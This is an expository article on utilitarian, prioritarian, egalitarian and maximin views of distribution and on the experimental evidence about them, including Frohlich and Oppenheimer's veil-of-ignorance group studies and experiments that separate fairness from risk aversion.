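# How People Weigh Equality, Priority and Total Welfare: The Experimental Evidence and Its Use in Learning from Human Feedback

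## Three views of distribution and what an experiment can tell apart

Distributive ethics is the branch of moral and political philosophy that compares outcomes by how well off they leave different people. A government that sets a tax schedule, or a hospital that decides which patients to treat first, makes some people's lives go better and others' worse, and philosophers disagree about which pattern to prefer. Utilitarians look only at the sum of well-being, or welfare, which means how well people's lives go rather than what money or goods they have. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, while egalitarians object to the gaps between people. Since the 1970s, economists, psychologists and political scientists have put such choices to ordinary people in questionnaires and in laboratory games for real money. Their findings matter to developers who train AI systems on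 human judgements, because those judgements reflect views about who should get what.

Ordinary opinion surveys cannot settle which of these views people hold. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) point out in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* that a utilitarian, a prioritarian and a follower of the philosopher John Rawls could all agree that "income differences should be reduced". An experimenter needs choices on which they would disagree, and must state each view exactly to find them.

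### The views as formulas

Take a fixed group of n people and write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for their levels of well-being. On the total-welfare view, the utilitarian one, the better distribution has the larger sum:

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The priority view owes its prominence to the philosopher Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture he gave in 1991. He put it this way: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the usual formal version, in which each level of well-being passes through a function g before the summing:

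g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The function g is increasing, so a benefit to anyone raises the score. It is also concave, so the same benefit adds less when the recipient starts at a higher level. If g is the square root, a rise from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the score, while a rise from 4 to 7 adds only about 0.65.

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, hold that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Hardly anyone holds only that, because it gives no reason to prefer a world where all flourish equally to one where all suffer equally. The workable version of the equality view therefore adds up well-being and subtracts a penalty for inequality:

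(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) − k × (the sum of the gaps between every pair of people)

This is one of many possible penalties, and k sets its weight. An egalitarian thinks a low position matters because others are better off, whereas a prioritarian thinks it matters because of its absolute level. Parfit illustrates the priority view with people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down.

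Maximin, the rule associated with Rawls, ranks distributions only by min(u₁, …, uₙ), the level of the worst-off person. It ranks (5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 20) equally, even though the second is better for one person and worse for nobody. *Original position arguments* recounts that the economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in 1970. Some philosophers answer it with leximin, a lexical version of the rule that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

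Most of the empirical work uses one family of concave functions, which the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on prioritarian policy, write it over well-being as

the sum of uᵢ^(1−γ) / (1−γ), for γ ≥ 0 and γ ≠ 1,

with the sum of ln uᵢ taking its place at γ = 1. The number γ is the inequality-aversion parameter. It says how fast the social value of an extra unit falls as its recipient gets better off: a unit that goes to someone with twice as much well-being counts for 1/2^γ as much, which is half at γ = 1 and a quarter at γ = 2. At γ = 0 the formula is the plain total. At γ = ½ it ranks distributions as the square root does, and as γ grows it approaches leximin. Atkinson himself wrote the function over incomes and, according to *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (2019), took his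 cue from work on risk aversion. He also defined the "equally distributed equivalent", the level which would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The shortfall of that level below the mean, as a fraction of the mean, is his measure of inequality.

### Three choices among three people

The table shows scores for three pairs of distributions, with k set at ¼ for the equality view. The numbers in the distributions are levels of well-being in Parfit's sense, where each unit is a roughly equal benefit, so a rise from 9 to 10 helps a person about as much as a rise from 99 to 100.

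| Distribution | Total | Square-root priority | Equality (k = ¼) | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | 15 | 6.71 | 15 | 5 |
| (6, 10, 20) | **36** | **10.08** | **29** | **6** |
| | | | | |
| (2, 10, 12) | **24** | 8.04 | 19 | 2 |
| (6, 8, 8) | 22 | **8.11** | **21** | **6** |
| | | | | |
| (5, 5, 20) | **30** | **8.94** | **22.5** | 5 |
| (6, 6, 6) | 18 | 7.35 | 18 | **6** |

Levelling down makes a distribution more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off. A move from (6, 10, 20) to (5, 5, 5) does this, and here everybody loses. Only an egalitarian with k above 0.75 could choose it. Parfit calls people who would sometimes level down strong egalitarians, and those who never would moderate egalitarians. With three people and this penalty, a moderate egalitarian must have k below ½, because each unit that goes to the best-off person widens two gaps.

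Moderates and utilitarians thus pick the same option, but they disagree about whether the option they reject, (5, 5, 5), is better in any respect. Moderates must say that it is. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must find something good in a disaster that ruins the better off and helps no one. Some philosophers reply that only the overall verdict matters, but Parfit (2012) argues that a theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. Because choices show only overall verdicts, an experiment can identify strong egalitarians, but it can't show whether people who reject (5, 5, 5) hold the belief that Parfit objects to.

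In a choice between (2, 10, 12) and (6, 8, 8), the total-welfare view favors the first distribution and the other views favor the second. The second has two fewer units of well-being in total, but its worst-off person has four more. A square-root prioritarian prefers it only narrowly, since the first is as good as everyone having 7.18 and the second is as good as everyone having 7.30. Picking (6, 8, 8) shows that a participant cares about more than the total, but the participant could be a prioritarian, an egalitarian or a follower of maximin.

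Square-root priority favors (5, 5, 20) over (6, 6, 6), while maximin favors (6, 6, 6), because moving to the equal distribution gives the two worst-off people one more unit each but takes fourteen from the best-off person. Choosing (6, 6, 6) doesn't show that someone follows maximin, since a prioritarian whose γ exceeds about 3.1 would also choose it, as would an egalitarian with k above 0.4. One choice only puts a bound on the parameter, and estimating it more precisely takes a series of choices that vary how much the best-off person loses for each unit the worst-off gain.

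Separating priority from equality is harder still because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any priority ranking can also be written as a total minus some measure of inequality. The two views differ in how they treat bystanders, the people whose level the choice doesn't change. On the priority view, a bystander's level never affects the comparison between two outcomes, a property called separability. In the encyclopedia's example, Able rises from 50 to 54, Baker falls from 100 to 90, and Rick's level stays the same. With the penalty used above, the change raises the score from 195 to 196 if Rick is at 70, but lowers it from 115 to 114 if he is at 10. A square-root prioritarian rejects the change in both cases. By varying only the bystander's level, an experimenter can therefore detect a difference that the three pairs in the table miss.

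### Money in place of well-being

Nearly all the experiments distribute money, or points that participants exchange for money, which can make the formulas impossible to tell apart. Suppose a utilitarian believes that a person's well-being equals the square root of their income. This utilitarian ranks income distributions by the sum of the square roots. So does someone who applies square-root priority directly to incomes, so no number of choices over money will distinguish the two. For example, both are indifferent between a distribution with incomes of 400 and 3,600 and one with incomes of 1,600 each, since 20 + 60 = 40 + 40. Both would give up 800 of the 4,000 to have the rest shared evenly.

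A little algebra shows how general this is. Let well-being be y^(1−a), where y is income and a, between 0 and 1, says how fast money loses its usefulness. Apply Atkinson's function with parameter γ to that well-being. The result is again an Atkinson function over income, with a parameter e that satisfies

1 − e = (1 − a)(1 − γ).

If the experimenter estimates e to be 0.75, the participant could be a utilitarian with a = 0.75, a prioritarian with γ = 0.75 who equates money with well-being, or someone with both a and γ at 0.5. Schokkaert and Tarroux therefore conclude that the income studies cannot rigorously distinguish utilitarians from prioritarians, and that the studies' estimates do not measure aversion to inequality in well-being.

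Parfit himself distinguished the diminishing marginal utility of resources from the diminishing marginal moral importance of well-being. The first means that the same sum usually does less for someone who already has plenty, and utilitarians accept it too. Only the priority view adds the second. Utilitarians and prioritarians can therefore disagree when the worse-off person would benefit less. Parfit takes his example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines a family with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. A move to the city, where the second child can get treatment, leaves the children at well-being levels of (20, 10). A move to the suburb, where the first would flourish, leaves them at (25, 9). A utilitarian chooses the suburb because the worse-off child gains less from being favoured. Square-root priority gives the same answer, but a prioritarian with a γ of about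 1.9 or more chooses the city. To test cases like this, the experimenter has to state well-being directly, which a small number of studies have done.

Even then, a sceptic can object that prioritarianism and utilitarianism are the same view. If the prioritarian's score is the sum of g(u), we could call g(u) the person's well-being, and the prioritarian would then be a utilitarian. The philosopher John Broome has pressed this doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a measure of well-being has to be plausible independently of the moral ranking. That seems right, but it means that participants in the experiment must understand a well-being score of 20 as twice a score of 10 before any moral weighting, without discounting the upper part of the scale.

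Measuring outcomes in money also makes it harder to test for levelling down. A participant who prefers lower but equal incomes may hold the equality view, or may believe that poor people suffer from seeing others get rich, so that equal incomes could produce more total well-being. Parfit's Divided World rules out the second explanation. In it, two populations live on either side of an Atlantic that nobody has crossed. Either half of humanity is at a well-being level of 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140. Neither group knows of the other, so envy and humiliation cannot explain a preference for everyone being at 140, although a strong enough priority for the worse off still can. When laboratory participants learn one another's payoffs, envy and humiliation remain possible explanations.

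Choices about money are still informative. Under the transfer principle, also called Pigou–Dalton, moving income from a richer to a poorer person is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their order. Holders of the three views disagree about the principle when it is applied to well-being, since a shift from (10, 2, 25, 5) to (7, 5, 25, 5) leaves the total unchanged and a utilitarian indifferent. They all accept it for income, provided that money does more for people who have less of it. A participant's rejection of such an income transfer is therefore hard to explain on either a utilitarian or a prioritarian view.

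### Where the participant stands

Results also depend on what the chooser has at stake. Stakeholders choose a distribution that affects their own payoff. Spectators choose for others and neither gain nor lose by the choice. Participants behind a veil of ignorance choose before they know which place in the distribution will be theirs, though in most laboratory versions they know that every place is equally likely.

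In Schokkaert and Tarroux's simple model, a participant values an outcome as their own payoff plus α times the social value of the whole distribution. A spectator's own payoff never changes, so their choices depend only on social value, but a stakeholder's choices depend on both terms, so a selfish choice is weak evidence of what they think is fair. Critics reply that spectators have no incentive to choose carefully. Experimenters usually respond by paying other people, in the room or online, the amounts the spectator assigned them.

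The dictator game is the simplest design with a stakeholder. One participant, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a division, and a responder either accepts it, so that both receive their shares, or rejects it, so that both receive nothing. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 changes the payoffs from (8, 2) to (0, 0). In money this is levelling down, but the responder may want only to punish the proposer, not to close the gap between them.

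Experimenters adapt the dictator game by having a spectator divide money between two strangers under the constraint q × y₁ + y₂ = z. Here z is the budget, y₁ is the smaller payoff, y₂ is the larger, and the price q is how much the richer person gives up for the poorer person to gain one unit. Suppose z = 12. At q = 1 the total is 12 however the spectator divides it, so anyone with any concern for the poorer person chooses (6, 6). At q = 2, someone who maximizes total income picks (0, 12), someone who follows maximin picks (4, 4), and someone who maximizes the sum of the square roots of the incomes picks (2, 8). In general, an Atkinson spectator sets the ratio y₂/y₁ equal to q^(1/e), so each choice at a price above 1 yields an estimate of e.

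Rawls and the economist Harsanyi disagreed about how people would choose behind the veil. In Rawls's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it, the choice is a general agreement among the members of an ongoing society. Rawls denied the parties any knowledge of the probabilities of ending up in each position, and argued that they would therefore guard against the worst one by choosing according to maximin. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. His chooser assigns an equal chance to being each member of society and maximizes expected utility, which for a fixed population is equivalent to maximizing the total. Between (2, 10, 12) and (6, 8, 8), Harsanyi's chooser takes the first because its average is higher (8 against about 7.3), while Rawls's parties take the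 second because its worst position is better (6 against 2).

Gustafsson (2018) observes in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that much of the later argument concerns whether Rawls can plausibly withhold the probabilities. Harsanyi's second defence of making them equal was that this assumption can express the moral principle that everyone's interests carry the same weight. Experiments that tell participants their chances are equal are closer to Harsanyi's set-up than to Rawls's.

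But equal chances do not guarantee a utilitarian choice. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, argues that a chooser behind the veil should give extra weight to bad prospects. A chooser who gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 to the worst, middle and best positions ranks distributions among three people exactly as the gap penalty with k = ¼ does. Caution about one's own fate and dislike of inequality can therefore lead to the same choices, and many later experiments try to distinguish the two.

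### Why ask people at all

One reason these experiments matter to ethics comes from Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Allard and Cova, in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, stress that Rawls wanted theorists to set out other people's moral conceptions as well as their own. Schokkaert and Tarroux warn that the typical ethical observer is a highly educated white male professor in the top tenth of the income distribution, whose intuitions may be biased accordingly. Defenders of expertise say that trained intuitions are more reliable. Allard and Cova reply that this argument is stronger in epistemology than in political philosophy, since most people often have reason to think about fairness.

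Knowing what people believe about justice is also useful in practice. A democratic government can hardly carry out a theory of justice that most citizens reject, and even a reformer who thinks the citizens are mistaken needs to know their views to persuade them.

Neither reason makes the majority right. Participants may have misread the question, or may answer differently once they see what their answer implies. They also disagree with one another, and whether to follow the average, the median or the largest group is a moral question that we cannot settle from the data. Allard and Cova argue that real choices behind a veil do not directly refute Rawls, because his parties are idealized agents who do not know their own principles of justice, and he designed their situation to fit considered judgements about fairness. But a widespread judgement can shift the burden of explanation. If most participants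 turn down a transfer from a richer to a poorer person, a prioritarian may keep the transfer principle, but ought to be able to say what those participants have overlooked.

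## Student groups choosing a principle of justice behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi each argued about what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, but neither put the question to anyone. The political scientists Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) put it to groups of students. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* reports that the groups could agree on a principle, and that most chose a guaranteed minimum income and, once everyone had that, the highest possible average. This principle differs from both Rawls's and Harsanyi's. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) later brought together 98 such sessions from universities in Florida, Maryland, Manitoba and Warsaw.

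### From the booklet to the ballot

Each session had five students, who did not know one another well. They began with a booklet that described four principles:

- maximize the lowest income, which is maximin
- maximize the average income, and so the total
- maximize the average once everyone has a stated minimum (the floor constraint)
- maximize the average as long as the gap between richest and poorest stays below a stated amount (the range constraint)

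Anyone who preferred a constraint had to specify its dollar amount. A sample problem showed how to use each principle to choose a distribution. The percentages are the chances of ending up in each income class.

| Income class | Chance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | 27,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | 24,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | 19,000 |
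| Medium low | 25% | 13,000 | 17,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Low | 10% | 12,000 | 13,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 |
| Average | | 20,750 | 19,150 | 19,850 | 18,050 |

Maximizing the average selects distribution 1, and maximizing the lowest income selects distribution 4. A floor constraint of $14,000 rules out distributions 1 and 2 and selects distribution 3, which has the higher average of the two that remain. A range constraint of $15,000 selects distribution 2.

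Students had to pass a test on this material before they could go on. Each then worked alone through four similar problems for real money. They chose a principle, drew a slip from a bag to find out their income class, and earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also listed what they would have earned under the other principles. In these paid rounds, they saw the average of each distribution but not the chances of landing in each income class, which changed from one problem to the next.

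The five students then had to agree on one principle to govern a larger payout, worth up to $40 each, from a set of distributions that none of them had seen. They talked for at least five minutes, and for about 25 on average, and could add principles of their own to the list. Discussion stopped only when all five voted by secret ballot to end it. They then voted secretly on the principles two at a time, and a principle won only if all five preferred it to every rival. The experimenters drew a distribution that fitted the winning principle, and each student drew an income class within it. If a group could not agree, the experimenters drew from the whole set at random.

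### What the groups chose

Later papers give different totals for these experiments because they count different sessions. The experimenters imposed a principle on ten of the 98 groups, which leaves 88 that could choose. Five of those decided by majority rule and 83 needed unanimity. Seven of the 83, all in Poland, reached no agreement, so 81 of the 88 groups chose a principle. The table, from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's full count, covers all 88.

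| Version of the experiment | Floor constraint | Highest average | Range constraint | Maximin | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Payoffs as losses from a $40 credit | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider income differences in practice rounds | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider differences and losses | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income from work | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
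| All | 63 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Of the groups that chose a principle, 78% chose the floor constraint and one chose maximin. The 18 groups in the "income from work" row faced a somewhat different problem, since they knew they would have to earn their money at some unspecified task, and three of the 15 that chose a floor also limited the range. Excluding those 18 groups barely changes the floor constraint's share, which becomes 48 of 63, or 76%.

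The floor constraint was also the usual choice at each site, but groups set the minimum at very different levels.

| Site | Groups choosing a floor | Mean floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | 10,269 | 10,500 |
| Maryland | 31 | 10,983 | 11,850 |
| Poland | 9 | 19,733 | 21,600 |

Two of the Maryland groups defined their floor by a formula, so the Maryland averages cover the other 29. The average floors in North America were a little above $10,000, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer treated as a rough poverty line. Individual groups set floors as low as $2,000 and as high as $24,000.

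Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) described the Polish replication in *Principles of Distributive Justice*. Nine groups chose a floor, two chose a range constraint, one chose the highest average, and seven failed to agree. Those seven failures are probably weak evidence about Polish attitudes, because the moderators mistakenly called for a vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock. North American groups could resume discussion after a deadlock.

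Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether the veil made students' choices impartial. Students in an experiment still know their sex, their politics and what they expect to earn, and a group's choice would hardly be impartial if such facts predicted it. Polish and North American participants differed in age, ambitions and attitudes to luck, yet none of the background measures predicted which principle a group adopted. This is limited evidence of impartiality, because nearly four in five groups chose the same principle, which left little variation for background to explain. Among individuals in the early sessions, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey did find a weak link to background. Students whose parents paid a larger share of their college costs tended to favor the floor constraint less (a correlation of −0.19).

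Although participants didn't know their income class, the height of the floor their group chose still varied with their political views. A group's average support for redistribution, measured by four questions about equality and the role of government, accounted for 44% of the variation in floors. Support for redistribution and location together accounted for 57%.

### Enough for everyone, or insurance for oneself

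Most groups did not want anybody to go hungry, worried that a generous minimum income would reduce the incentive to work, and disliked a ceiling on what people could earn. One student wanted everyone to have the basic things and added, "After that I don't really care." Another wanted to be rich without "the feeling that there are people hungry". Some gave reasons a utilitarian might give, for example that poverty breeds crime and so raises costs for everyone. Some were also thinking about their own payment from the experiment, and one said a minimum income meant that "you're not going to walk away empty".

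Two choices show how the floor constraint differs from maximin, maximizing total income, and priority. Suppose that the floor is $11,000 and that three people could have incomes, in thousands of dollars, of either (11, 11, 40) or (20, 20, 20). The floor constraint favors the first option, because everyone reaches the minimum and the total is 62 rather than 60. Maximin favors the second. Now suppose that the options are (10, 60, 60) and (11, 11, 11). The floor constraint and maximin both favor the second option, which brings one person up to the floor but reduces the total from 130 to 33. Maximizing total income favors the first. Square-root priority differs from the floor constraint in both cases, favoring (20, 20, 20) and then (10, 60, 60). It gives a benefit gradually less weight as the recipient's income rises, whereas the floor constraint gives absolute weight to reaching the floor and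 counts every dollar above it equally.

The students' favorite principle is closest in form to a sufficiency view, which holds that what matters is that everyone has enough. But their choice isn't enough to conclude that they held this view. Anyone who held the priority view had no matching principle to vote for and may have seen a high minimum as the closest option. Anyone who agreed with Harsanyi had the same problem, because the booklet offered average income rather than average well-being. A utilitarian has good reason to vote for a minimum income if money does far more for people who have little of it.

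A purely selfish student might do so too, as insurance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who objected that Rawls's case for maximin is really a case for insuring against calamity. We insure a house against fire without arranging our whole lives around the worst that could happen. The transcripts contain both motives, sometimes in a single speech, and the votes do not show which one was at work. However, a simple lottery-price measure of attitudes to risk hardly correlated with the rankings. The result is evidence against maximin as a description of what people want in this situation, but it does not show which of the other views they hold.

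### How far the menu and the setting shaped the answer

The list of principles made the floor constraint an easy compromise, because people who disagreed deeply could vote for it together and bargain over the level. In the sample problem, a floor of $15,000 leads to the same distribution as maximin, and a floor of $12,000 leads to the same one as maximizing the average. One participant noticed that if the floor is too high, the rule turns into maximizing the lowest income. The level that groups picked is therefore more informative than the name of the principle. A floor of $11,000 would have changed the outcome in three of the four standard practice problems, lowering average income by $6,000, $2,650 and $1,640. Maximin would have lowered it by more in all four, including by $8,750 in the second. The typical North American floor was therefore a real but limited sacrifice of income.

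Groups could invent other principles, and a few combined the ones they were given. But the instructions excluded strict equality on the ground that it might not be achievable. The booklet also described maximin in an unflattering and inaccurate way, saying that no one's income could rise under it unless the poorest person's rose too. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected a mixed principle to win, and they concede that a double-blind design would have protected better against unintended cues.

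The need for unanimity produced part of the agreement. All five members ranked the group's principle first in only 20 of the 76 groups that agreed unanimously, so in most of these groups somebody gave way. But on first reading, before any practice round or discussion, 57% of participants already ranked the floor constraint first, and 10% ranked maximin first. After the group decision, those shares were 70% and 4%. Discussion enlarged the majority, whether by argument or by conformity. Where the experimenters imposed the floor without discussion, rankings hardly changed.

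Teng, Wang and Yang's *Justice, What Money Can Buy* describes an experiment by Herne and Suojanen (2004) in which failure to agree was very costly. When participants knew which position each of them held, 60% chose maximin, but few did behind the veil. A likely reason is that someone who knows they will be at the bottom can use their veto to hold out for better terms, while nobody behind a veil has that reason to use it. If so, the maximin choices reflect bargaining power more than impartial judgement.

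Students also give up no earnings when they choose a floor before doing any work. To test whether support would last, Frohlich and Oppenheimer had students correct spelling mistakes for pay over three rounds, and taxed the higher earners to bring the others up to the floor. They compared 11 groups that had chosen the floor with ten that had it imposed on them. Of 105 participants, 68 ranked the floor constraint first before the work began and 66 after it ended. People who received transfers went on to produce more in the groups that had chosen the floor and less in the groups that had not. But only the groups that chose had also held a discussion, so it is unclear whether the choice or the discussion made the difference.

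Students are younger than most people and have better prospects, and may find it hard to imagine ending up at the bottom. Other researchers have repeated the design in South Korea and elsewhere, and in 2026 with AI agents in place of people. The political scientists Karpowitz and Mendelberg went beyond students, studying 470 people in 94 groups of five at two sites in the United States. Participants were 18 to 78 years old, though the average age was only about 28. The appendix to *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women’s Distinctive Voice?* reports that before discussion, only 11% ranked maximin first and 16% ranked no redistribution first, while the floor constraint had an average rank of 1.59 on a scale from 1 to 4.

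The floors in these groups averaged about $27,000, which is hard to compare with 1980s dollars. They varied with the group's composition and voting rule. Among mixed groups that decided by majority, those with mostly women set the floor about $3,600 higher than those with mostly men. Under unanimity that difference disappeared, but groups with a liberal majority set the floor about $8,300 higher than the rest. As in the earlier experiments, groups agreed that there should be a minimum but differed on how high it should be.

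### When the bottom position is very costly

The objection about small stakes bears directly on Rawls's argument, because his parties choose maximin to avoid a position they could not accept. In the student sessions, the worst outcome was going home with less pocket money. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the low incomes more alarming by widening the gaps in the practice rounds and by presenting payoffs as losses from a $40 credit. No group in those versions chose maximin, and half of all the choices for the highest average came from the losses version with ordinary gaps. But these changes altered the presentation far more than the amount of money at stake.

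In 2013, Teng and colleagues had students at National Taiwan University choose, alone, how to split money between two people before a draw decided which of the two they would be. The options ran from (240, 0) to (80, 80) and beyond, and every 20 units the first person gave up brought the second only 10. The worse-off position also mattered for the next task, in which each participant earned money by moving sliders on a screen to their exact midpoint. Participants completed an average of 12.7 sliders with a numerical scale and 5.6 without one. The scale represents what Rawls calls a primary good, something a person needs whatever their plans are.

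In one version, participants could see the scale only if their share of the split was at least 75. The maximin split of (80, 80) was the only one that let both people see it, and 54% chose it. When everyone could see the scale whatever their share, 14% chose that split.

This is the strongest support for maximin in any of these experiments, but it may not show a special concern for the worst off. Each slider paid 30 units, so losing the scale cost the average person about 210. Someone who cared only about their own expected earnings would have compared the two extremes as follows:

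- (240, 0) gives an average of 120 from the split, with a one-in-two chance of losing about 210, for a net value of about 15.
- (80, 80) gives an average of 80 with no such risk.

Maximin was the better bet. With a threshold of 35, a split of (160, 40) already secured the scale for both people, and choices followed expected utility, with no sign of an extra preference for maximin. Teng and colleagues read Rawls as saying that maximin is the rational choice when the worst outcome is bad enough. Harsanyi could accept that without changing his position, since his chooser would also take (80, 80).

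In a later version without the cliff edge, the split determined how precisely each person had to place the sliders. People could expect to complete slightly fewer sliders on average under the equal division than under the most unequal one. Even so, 35% chose the equal division, compared with 21% when only money was at stake. Rawls would expect a difference in this direction, but with about 40 people in each condition, it could easily be due to chance.

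## Whether choices behind a veil show fairness or caution

The student groups may have voted for a guaranteed minimum income out of concern for the poor or out of fear of ending up poor themselves. Later experimenters tried to tell the two motives apart by offering the same choice twice, once when it affected another person and once when it affected only the chooser.

### The same budget as a gamble and as a division

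The economist Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, had students at the University of Mannheim divide €12 between a rich position and a poor one. All the money began in the rich position, and the poor position gained only 50 cents for each euro that a student moved. With the poorer position listed first, the results ran from (0, 12), if nothing moved, through (2, 8) to (4, 4), which took a transfer of eight. The experiment had three versions:

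- In the dictator game, participants knew that they held the rich position.
- In the veil version, participants chose first. The computer then gave them one of the two positions, with equal chances, and gave another student the other.
- In the gamble, everything was as in the veil version except that nobody received the other position, and the experimenter kept its money.

A transfer of four gives the participant an even chance of €2 or €8 in both the veil version and the gamble. If people choose differently in the two, the reason must be the other student. The 50% loss is essential because without it, anyone who disliked risk would choose (6, 6) in the gamble and could not show any further concern for equality behind the veil.

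| Average transfer (€) | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Gamble | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Veil | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

Participants moved almost as much money in the gamble, where there was nobody to be fair to, as behind the veil (3.1 versus 3.5). Across all participants, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20), but it was significant when Hörisch compared the two choices of each of the 131 students who made both (p = 0.04). Of these students, 35% moved more behind the veil, 21% less and 44% the same amount. Women accounted for the whole effect, and only 40 women took part in the veil version.

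Behind the veil, 14% of participants chose the equal split of (4, 4), the maximin choice, compared with 4% in the gamble. Utilitarian critics of Rawls had argued that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose maximin. Hörisch found that 14 people chose the equal split when another student was involved but not in the gamble, and only three chose it both times. So caution was not the whole reason for most of the few who chose maximin behind the veil. The choice also did not require infinite risk aversion in this experiment. Because students could move only whole euros, someone who applied Atkinson's function to their own payoff would pick (4, 4) in the gamble with a parameter of about 4.

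The journal version, published under the name Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), concludes that many people want more equality behind the veil both as insurance and for its own sake. Another team's paper, *Is the Veil of Ignorance Only a Concept About Risk in Loss Contexts?*, repeats the design with losses in place of gains. It reports more equal choices when another person was affected, and this time the difference appeared among men too.

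### What it means to treat the two alike

A participant who moves the same amount in both versions may be selfish, since the other student's presence makes no difference to the choice. By Harsanyi's argument, the participant may instead be a utilitarian who believes that money is equally useful to everyone. If the usefulness of an amount of money is its square root, a selfish participant and this utilitarian would both move €4.

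A prioritarian, by contrast, would move more money behind the veil than in the gamble. Suppose this person is as cautious as the other two and so moves €4 in the gamble. If well-being is the square root of money and the person applies square-root priority to it behind the veil, the best whole-euro transfer is €5, which gives (2.5, 7). Someone who dislikes gaps between people would also move more behind the veil. A larger transfer therefore shows a concern beyond caution, but it does not show whether that concern is priority or equality, because with only two people there is no bystander whose level the experimenter can vary.

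Frignani and Ponti (2011), in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, found no such further concern. They had 192 students at the University of Alicante choose among four pairs of prizes in each of 24 rounds. Some knew which prize would be theirs, some chose behind a veil, and some faced private lotteries. For choices behind the veil and in the lotteries, they modelled the value of each option as its average prize minus c times half the gap between the prizes. They estimated c at 0.35 behind the veil and 0.32 in the lotteries, a difference that was not statistically significant. When students knew their position, the weight on the gap was lower, at 0.27. Frignani and Ponti conclude in the 2012 journal article that risk aversion is enough to explain choices behind the veil.

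That conclusion is stronger than the data warrant. Different students took part in each version, so an average could hide opposite effects on different people. The model's predictions can also change abruptly with c. On Hörisch's budget it would predict, apart from random error, a choice of (0, 12) whenever c is below one third and (4, 4) whenever c is above it. The two estimates fall on either side of one third, so a difference too small to detect in Alicante could still change the predicted choice elsewhere.

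The averages hide opposite changes among individuals. In *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2022) gave 92 students at Xiamen University 40 budgets, each once as a gamble and once behind a veil. Giving the poor position one more unit took between one and five units from the rich position, depending on the budget. On average, participants put 30.4 units in the poor position in the gambles and 30.3 behind the veil. But 24 of them gave the poor position significantly more behind the veil, 17 gave it significantly less, and 51 showed no detectable difference. If nobody had treated the two differently, a test at this significance level would have picked out only about five people.

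One participant gambled nearly everything on the good outcome when alone but chose almost equal divisions behind the veil. Another insured heavily in the gambles, even at high prices, but chose very unequal divisions when a second person was involved. People like the second participant are careful with their own money but prefer a larger total for the pair.

The 51 are a mixed group, because some of them chose too erratically for any difference to show. Heufer and colleagues also compared the shape of each person's preferences in the two settings, without relying on average differences. With this method, they classed 33% of participants as leaning towards equality, 28% as leaning towards the total and 17% as treating the two settings alike. The other 22% fitted none of these groups. The sizes of the groups therefore depend heavily on the method, but under both methods some people lean each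 way.

The three groups behaved similarly in the gambles, which suggests that a person's caution does not predict what they want for others. Heufer and colleagues kept this finding in their 2025 published version. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005) did find a connection in *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, when they asked people to choose between imagined societies and between lotteries. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality. Most participants would also have given up some income to live in a more equal society, beyond what they would give up to protect themselves against being poor, though the choices were hypothetical.

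Their median estimate of risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Someone that risk-averse would move €7 in Hörisch's gamble, but her participants moved about €3 on average. People may well be more cautious about a whole life's income than about €12, so an estimate from one setting predicts choices in the other poorly.

People's choices as dictators also leave it unclear whether their choices behind a veil show fairness or caution. In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Kariv and Zame (2009) proved that someone who gives nothing as a dictator should make the same choices in the gamble and behind the veil. The proof assumes that people first judge each final outcome on its own and only then take account of the probabilities. Many of the selfish dictators among their participants, who came from UCLA and Yale Law School, did choose the same way in both settings, but a substantial number did not. Some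 people who keep everything as dictators may therefore still respond to the other person's payoff when neither has a claim to the better position.

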